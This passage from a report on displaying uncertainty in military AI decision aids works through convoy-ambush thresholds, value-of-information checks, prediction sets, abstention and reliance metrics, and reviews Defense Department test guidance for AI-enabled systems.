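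In *Yes, No, Maybe So*, Dreslin and Baweja (2025) of the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory proposed interviews with analysts at four U.S. national laboratories. The analysts would describe how they handle uncertainty now and react to AI outputs that express it in different ways. Dreslin and Baweja also suggested a later experiment to measure how different formats affect trust, reliance and accuracy. The interviews had not begun when the report came out in July 2025. The laboratory's page for the report still described only the plan in June 2026, and no results appear to have followed.

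### Plans that depend on the enemy

A summary mostly describes past events, so someone can compare it with its sources. A course of action, the military term for one possible plan, also depends on future events. *Architecture of an AI-Based Automated Course of Action Generation System* (Park, Shim and Kim, 2026) describes how AI could assist each step of planning. Staff analyse the mission, develop several courses of action, test them in wargames and recommend one. They also study the ground and the enemy to forecast what the enemy will do. Park and colleagues stress that plans rely heavily on this forecast, and that a plan built on a wrong forecast may fail and put troops at greater risk.

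An invented choice between two plans shows what a single score would leave out.

| Enemy response | Forecast chance | Plan A succeeds | Plan B succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defends the river | 60% | 90% | 70% |
| Withdraws to the hills | 30% | 40% | 65% |
| Counterattacks | 10% | 20% | 65% |
| Overall | | 68% | 68% |

Both plans have a 68% chance of success, but Plan A relies on the enemy defending the river. If the forecast changes to 30% for a defence, 50% for a withdrawal and 20% for a counterattack, Plan A drops to 51% and Plan B only to about 67%. An enemy who learns of Plan A can also counterattack and cut the plan's chance of success to 20%. The forecast therefore holds only while the enemy doesn't know which plan has been chosen, and a commander may prefer to compare the plans by their worst rows.

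Different statements in a plan call for different responses. "The bridge will carry tanks" is a factual claim that an engineer may be able to check today. "Fuel will arrive by 04:00" is an assumption about friendly forces, so the staff can monitor it and set a time for switching to another plan if the fuel is late. "The enemy reserve will stay where it is" may be impossible to check in advance, so the staff need a second plan in case it moves. A commander who sees only "82% confidence" on the plan can't tell these cases apart.

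The usual ways of estimating a language model's uncertainty work poorly for plans. The token probabilities in "the enemy will withdraw" measure how predictable those words are in the text, not how likely the enemy is to withdraw. If a model drafts ten plans and all ten cross the same bridge, the agreement may come from an unstated assumption. The model's stated confidence is hard to calibrate because commanders carry out one plan and never learn how the rejected ones would have gone.

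Wargames supply some of the missing outcomes. If a plan succeeds in 80 of 100 simulated runs, its estimated success rate in the simulator is 80%, with a standard error of about four percentage points. Ten thousand runs would reduce that error to less than half a point, but they would not correct the error that arises if the simulated enemy behaves differently from the real one. Similarly, 97% of the AI plans in the Air Force's DASH-3 test were viable, but a viable plan can still fail if the opponent does something unexpected.

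An aid could prompt the language model to list the assumptions behind its plan, much as the Navy's display after the Vincennes listed the assumptions behind a threat assessment. But the list might not match what shaped the plan. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, warns that an explanation can be readable and persuasive without reflecting how the model reached its answer.

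Staff can test the list by changing one assumption at a time and having the model plan again. If they remove the bridge and the new plan still sends tanks across it, the model is not using an assumption that it listed. If delaying the fuel by two hours changes the recommendation to Plan B, the commander needs to see the assumed fuel arrival time next to the recommendation, along with who can check it and by when.

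## How should a representation be chosen and tested for a given decision?

Information about uncertainty is useful to an operator when it could change what they do. Designers should therefore start from the decision and work out which actions the operator could take, how bad each mistake would be, and what else the operator could find out before having to act.

### The probability at which an action pays

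A supply convoy can take its usual road or reroute. The staff put the loss from rerouting at 10 units, for fuel and delay, and the loss from an ambush at 50. If p is the probability of an ambush on the usual road and the longer road is safe, the expected loss is 50p from going ahead and 10 from rerouting. The two are equal when p is 10/50, so the convoy should reroute when the risk is above 20%.

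Another convoy could need a different threshold for the same road. If it carries wounded soldiers and an ambush has a loss value of 200, it should reroute when the probability of an ambush is above 5%. An aid that displays only "go" has a threshold built in, and its developers can't know how bad each error would be for every convoy. A calibrated probability avoids this problem. Hullman, Wu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* that people who weigh errors differently can each apply their own loss values to it.

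The threshold also depends on when each loss occurs. *The Rational Agent Benchmark for Data Visualization* (Wu, Guo and colleagues, 2023) uses the example of salting a car park before a possible frost. Leaving it unsalted brings a loss of 100 if it freezes, salting brings a loss of 10 if it doesn't, and the other outcomes bring no loss. If p is the probability of a freeze, salting is the better choice when 100p is greater than 10(1 − p), which is when p is above 1/11, or about 9%. If the convoy's detour likewise counted as a loss only when there would have been no ambush, its threshold would fall from 20% to about 17%, and a convoy facing an 18% risk should then take the detour.

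Staff may be unwilling to put a number on lives, but they can infer how they weigh the outcomes from the choices they would make. An officer who would reroute at a 5% risk of ambush but not at 4% is treating an ambush as about 20 times as bad as the detour. Small errors near the threshold also do little harm. If an ambush counts as a loss of 50 and a detour as a loss of 10, the threshold is 20%, and going ahead at a 22% risk gives an average loss of 11, only one more than rerouting.

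### When 18% is not enough

Suppose the aid displays an ambush risk of 18% on both Monday and Tuesday. On Monday, a mortar team is firing at the road at irregular times, and nothing the staff could learn before departure would improve the estimate. On Tuesday, the risk depends on whether a militia has occupied a village beside the road. It is 34% if the militia has and 2% if it hasn't, and the two cases are equally likely. A drone flight costing 1 unit would show whether the militia is there.

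| Average cost | Monday | Tuesday |
|---|---|---|
| Go ahead | 9 | 9 |
| Reroute | 10 | 10 |
| Check, then decide | No useful check | 6.5 |

If the drone finds the village empty, the convoy goes ahead at an average cost of 1. If it finds the militia, the convoy reroutes at a cost of 10. The average of the two is 5.5, and the flight adds 1, for a total of 6.5. The convoy should therefore go ahead on Monday but wait for the drone on Tuesday, although the displayed probability is the same on both days.

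A check is only worth making if its result could change the action. If Tuesday's risk were either 17% or 19%, the convoy would go ahead whatever the drone found, because both figures are below 20%. The same is true of a wider range, such as 2% to 16%. The check also has to be reliable enough. A drone that identified the state of the village correctly 80% of the time would bring the average cost to 8.1, which is still lower than the 9 expected without a flight. At 60%, the average cost would be 9.7, so the staff should not send the drone.

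Hullman and colleagues argue that a calibrated probability is all an ideal decision-maker needs to choose well, as long as that person has no information that the model lacks. Tuesday's case is consistent with this because they treat gathering more information as a further action with its own downsides, and the operator has to know what a check might reveal to evaluate that action.

Operators often have information that the model lacks. Suppose the aid has no data on whether engineers cleared the road that morning. They cleared it on a third of the days when the aid shows an 18% risk, and the risk on those days is 6%. On the other days it is 24%. The 18% is calibrated, but an officer who knows whether the road was cleared should go ahead on the cleared days and reroute on the rest, which lowers the expected loss from 9 to about 7.7. The officer can only do this safely if the display makes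 clear that the estimate excludes the engineers' work. If the estimate already included it, adjusting for it would count the same evidence twice.

### Matching the form to the decision

These cases suggest when each form of uncertainty information is useful.

| The operator's situation | What the aid should show | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A choice to make now, with no useful check | A probability | "Ambush risk 18%" |
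| A check that could move the risk across the threshold | A range and the check | "18% now, 2% or 34% after a drone flight" |
| Several possible identities, one of which the operator must rule out | A prediction set | "Truck or ambulance" |
| Knowledge that the aid lacks | A statement of what is missing | "Does not include today's engineer report" |
| An input unlike the training data, and someone else who can judge it | A refusal to answer | "No estimate: unfamiliar vehicle, sent to analyst" |

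A range is also useful when the staff can't agree on a base rate. If the risk is between 10% and 15% whichever base rate they use, the convoy should go ahead and they don't need to settle the disagreement. If it is between 15% and 30%, the decision depends on how cautious to be, and planning for the worst case would mean rerouting. The commander should make that choice, so the software should show the whole range instead of only the midpoint.

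Prediction sets leave readers more choice in how to use them. Hullman and colleagues describe an image-labelling study in which some people chose a label themselves and then checked whether it was in the set, while others considered only the labels in the set. In another study, clinicians used sets to rule out conditions that would make a treatment dangerous.

Different ways of reading a set of possible labels can lead to opposite decisions. Suppose an aid's sets are designed to contain the true label 90% of the time, and it displays "bus or missile launcher". Suppose also that taking cover is worthwhile if the chance of a launcher is above 20%. One officer splits 100% evenly between the two labels, gets a 50% chance of a launcher, and takes cover. Another starts from 90% and thinks buses are four times as common as launchers, so she gives the launcher a fifth of the 90%, or 18%, and carries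 on. A third plans for the worst item in the set and takes cover. If the aid has trustworthy probabilities for the two labels, it should display them with the set.

A set fits better when the question is whether something is still possible, such as whether a vehicle might be an ambulance. But the 90% coverage rate is an average over all vehicles, so the developer would have to check separately how often the sets for actual ambulances include "ambulance".

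### Hiding detail behind layers

An aid could display one line and show the rest when the user clicks. For missing information, Chung and Wark suggest putting a mark on the map and showing an explanation to users who select it. This saves space and lets people with different experience see different amounts of detail. Their review cites experiments in which uncertainty made inexperienced users much slower to decide but did not slow experienced ones.

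But a busy officer may not open the lower layer. If Tuesday's display had "18%" on top and "2% or 34%" underneath, that officer would send the convoy without the drone flight.

A sensible rule is to put anything that could change the next action on the top layer, with the reasons for it underneath. The top line would then be "18%" on Monday and "18%, drone flight could change this" on Tuesday. Developers can test whether they have followed the rule by showing some operators only the top layer and others the full detail. If the two groups decide differently, the lower layer probably contains something that belongs on top.

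The aid needs the decision's threshold to apply the rule. A range of 2% to 16% makes no difference to the supply convoy's decision, so the software could hide it. The convoy with the wounded has a threshold of 5%, which falls inside that range, so its commander has a reason to check. Staff should therefore be able to enter their own threshold, and the display should show which threshold it is using.

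### Letting the aid abstain

An aid can also decline to answer and hand the case to a person. This makes sense for inputs such as the newly invented camouflage pattern.

Whether an aid should hand a case to a person depends on the person as well as the aid. Suppose a wrong label counts as a loss of 20 units, an analyst's time counts as a loss of 1 unit per image, and the analyst mislabels 5% of images. The average loss from handing over an image is then 1 + 0.05 × 20, or 2 units. The average loss from using the aid's label is lower if its chance of being wrong is below 10%, so the aid should hand over images on which its confidence is below 90%. But those images may be hard for people too. If the analyst mislabels 25% of them, the average loss from handing over is 6 units, and the aid should keep every image on which its confidence is above 70%. The threshold would also be lower if the analyst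 were busy, because their time would be worth more.

There are several arguments against abstention:

- It fails when the aid is confidently wrong, as the image models were under heavy cloud.
- A refusal can hide a useful warning. An aid that stayed silent whenever it was less than 90% sure would suppress a 40% risk of ambush, which is twice the convoy's threshold.
- The workload can surge at the worst time. If an aid processes 200 images an hour and hands over 10%, an analyst who can check 30 will keep up. If bad weather raises the share to 60%, 90 images will be waiting after an hour.
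- Operators may take silence to mean that all is well.

Most of these problems are easier to manage if the aid withholds its recommendation but still reports its findings. The message should make clear that there is no reliable estimate, who is now handling the case, and what will happen until that person responds. A convoy waiting at the gate for an analyst is also at risk, and the staff should take that into account.

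### Comparing operators with the best possible decision

To judge a display, developers need to know how much it could have helped. Wu and colleagues calculate this by imagining an ideal decision-maker in the same experiment. The baseline is the best average score this person could get without the display, and the benchmark is the best average score with it. The difference is the value of the information.

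In the car-park example, the forecast low is always 5°C, but its standard deviation varies between 2 and 5 degrees, so the chance of freezing ranges from 0.6% to 15.9% and averages about 8%. Someone who sees no forecast should never salt the car park, which gives an average cost of 7.96. Someone who sees the uncertainty should salt on the two least certain kinds of day, which lowers the average cost to 5.69. Displaying only the expected temperature would not lower the cost, because that temperature never changes.

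Researchers can also use the calculation to spot a weak experiment before running it. Wu and colleagues imagine paying participants a dollar per trial, minus a cent for each unit of cost. A participant who read the display perfectly would earn 94.3 cents per trial, and one who never looked at it could earn 92. If such an experiment found no difference between two displays, that might be because participants had little to gain from reading either.

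The same method works for the convoy. In a test where half the trials have a 2% risk and half have 34%, the baseline loss is 9 and the benchmark is 5.5. Operators who average 7.25 have achieved half the improvement the display makes possible. To find out why they missed the rest, the tester can ask them to estimate the risk as well as make a choice. An operator who answers "34%" and goes ahead has read the display correctly but chosen badly, so training or a marked threshold may help. One who answers "10%" in the same trial has misread the display, which suggests the display is at fault.

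An experiment can show that a representation leads to poor decisions only if participants know what they are trying to achieve. *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions* (Hullman, Kale and Hartline, 2024) examined 46 studies of AI-assisted decisions. Thirty-nine drew conclusions about flaws in people's decisions, but only ten of those gave participants enough information to work out the best choice in at least one version of the task. If a study doesn't specify how bad each outcome is, researchers can't tell whether an officer who reroutes at a 15% risk has misjudged the risk or cares more about casualties than they assumed.

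They also argue that researchers should score a decision by what the person could have known, not by how it turned out. A commander who sends the convoy out at 18% on Monday and loses a truck has still made the better choice. In many studies this would count as an error, and the commander's superiors might also see it as one.

The benchmark measures how well people minimize the stated penalties for errors, which may be the wrong ones. It also requires the true probabilities. A tester can set these in a simulation but has to estimate them from field records, which may contain no two cases that are alike.

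### Following right advice and rejecting wrong advice

People can make more correct decisions just by agreeing with the aid more often, so testers have to report reliance on right and wrong advice separately. Raees and Papangelis describe two measures that some researchers now use. One is how often people switch to the aid's answer when they were wrong at first and the aid is right. The other is how often they keep their own answer when they were right and the aid is wrong. Both measures exclude cases where the person and the aid agreed from the start, because those cases reveal little about reliance.

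These measures require participants to answer before they see the advice, as they did in 20 of the 22 studies in the review. Answering first is impractical when an operator has only seconds, and it may make people think harder than they would in real operations. A military test could include another group that sees the advice immediately, and compare how often that group follows correct advice with how often it follows incorrect advice.

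Even separate rates do not show whether people relied on the aid too much or in the wrong cases. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) distinguish these two problems in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*. Suppose an officer and an aid disagree about 100 contacts, each either hostile or friendly. The aid is right on 80% of the 60 contacts seen in clear weather and 30% of the 40 seen in fog. An ideal officer would follow the aid only in clear weather and get 76 right.

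| Officer's behaviour | Times the officer follows the aid | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Follows it in clear weather only | 60 | 76 |
| Follows it in clear weather and half the time in fog | 80 | 68 |
| Follows it 60% of the time in any weather | 60 | 52 |

The officer who follows the aid 80 times relies on it too much and loses eight correct answers. The officer who follows it 60% of the time regardless of weather relies on it the right amount overall but loses 24 correct answers by following it in the wrong cases. A display that marked the foggy contacts might help the second officer, but telling them to "trust the aid less" would not.

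Guo and colleagues applied their method to three published experiments. In one, people answered law-school admission questions with an AI's help, and the original researchers suspected that explanations had made them rely on it too much. The reanalysis found that over-reliance had reduced performance only slightly, and that most of the loss came from accepting the AI's answers on the wrong questions. In another, people tried to spot fake hotel reviews. The AI was so much better than the participants that even an ideal combination of the two would have done little better than the AI alone, so the experiment was a poor test of teamwork.

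Before building a display, developers can estimate how much an AI's output could improve on decisions that people have already made without it, using the method Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025) present in *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making*. In their experiment, people gained more from a model that added more information beyond what their own decisions already reflected. For a watch officer who already reads radar well, a thermal-camera aid might therefore be more useful than a more accurate aid that uses the same radar. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) similarly argues that benchmark scores measure the value of the AI alone, while an assistant's value depends on how well it works together with the person's own information.

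### Testing under realistic conditions

Chung and Wark stress that participants should have the skills and experience of the people who will use the display. The AI should be realistic too, but seven of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed simulated it. Simulation lets researchers control the AI's errors, but a real aid's errors may be harder to spot. A military test should use the actual aid, or at least errors recorded from it, and give operators the same time limits and other duties they have on watch.

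Operators' responses to rare errors are hard to test. If an aid is wrong 2% of the time, an operator who sees 50 cases will meet one error on average. Raising the error rate to 30% would supply more errors but would also make operators more wary. It is better to keep the rate realistic and use many operators. A hundred operators with 50 cases each would meet about 100 errors in total, enough to estimate how often operators override wrong advice to within about ten percentage points. If operators in a small test catch all of ten errors, their true miss rate could still be as high as 26%, because operators with that miss rate would catch all ten about one time in 20.

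The test should also include data from conditions absent from the aid's training data, such as a new region, a damaged sensor or an enemy decoy. Testers should introduce some of these changes partway through without warning operators, and record how many cases operators see before they start to rely on the aid less. For use in a new theatre, the most important result is how well the display works when the aid's accuracy changes.

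### What US test guidance requires

The US Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) sets procedures for operational testing of AI-enabled systems, and several of these procedures match the recommendations above. Testers must withhold from the developers an independent set of test data that includes examples unlike the training data. The test strategy must cover how people and the system work together. Evaluators consider how well users can predict and interpret the system's actions, including when it leaves its expected operating conditions, and whether users can recognise and react to unexpected behaviour.

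The manual does not prescribe how a display should express uncertainty. Its example metrics for models are accuracy, precision and recall, which an overconfident aid could score well on. It also excludes generative AI until test procedures for it mature, so it does not cover the language models that now summarise reports and draft plans.

The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) recommends that earlier stages of development include tests of calibrated trust, realistic missions from early on, and attention to unusual cases and conditions with little training data. It also advises testers to keep measuring a system's performance after it enters service, set levels at which someone must intervene, and consider re-evaluating both the users and the AI. The guidebook acknowledges that there are few good measures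 of how closely test data match the conditions of use, so experts will often have to judge this. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, similarly warns that technical measures may not track performance in operations.

Following this guidance takes staff. Oliverio (2026) reports in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* that the Pentagon office that oversees responsible use of AI had filled only three of its ten authorised posts by February 2026. The guidebook also draws on test frameworks from the Pentagon's chief AI office, which has since been given a new name and a redesigned website. Vincent (2026) reports in *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* that experts want the renamed office to share more information with the public, as its predecessor did.

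The manual already requires a strategy for evaluating people and the AI together. Without waiting for new rules, a programme manager could use that strategy to specify the decision and its consequences, the largest acceptable calibration error in each type of terrain and weather, and the lowest acceptable rate at which operators override wrong advice.
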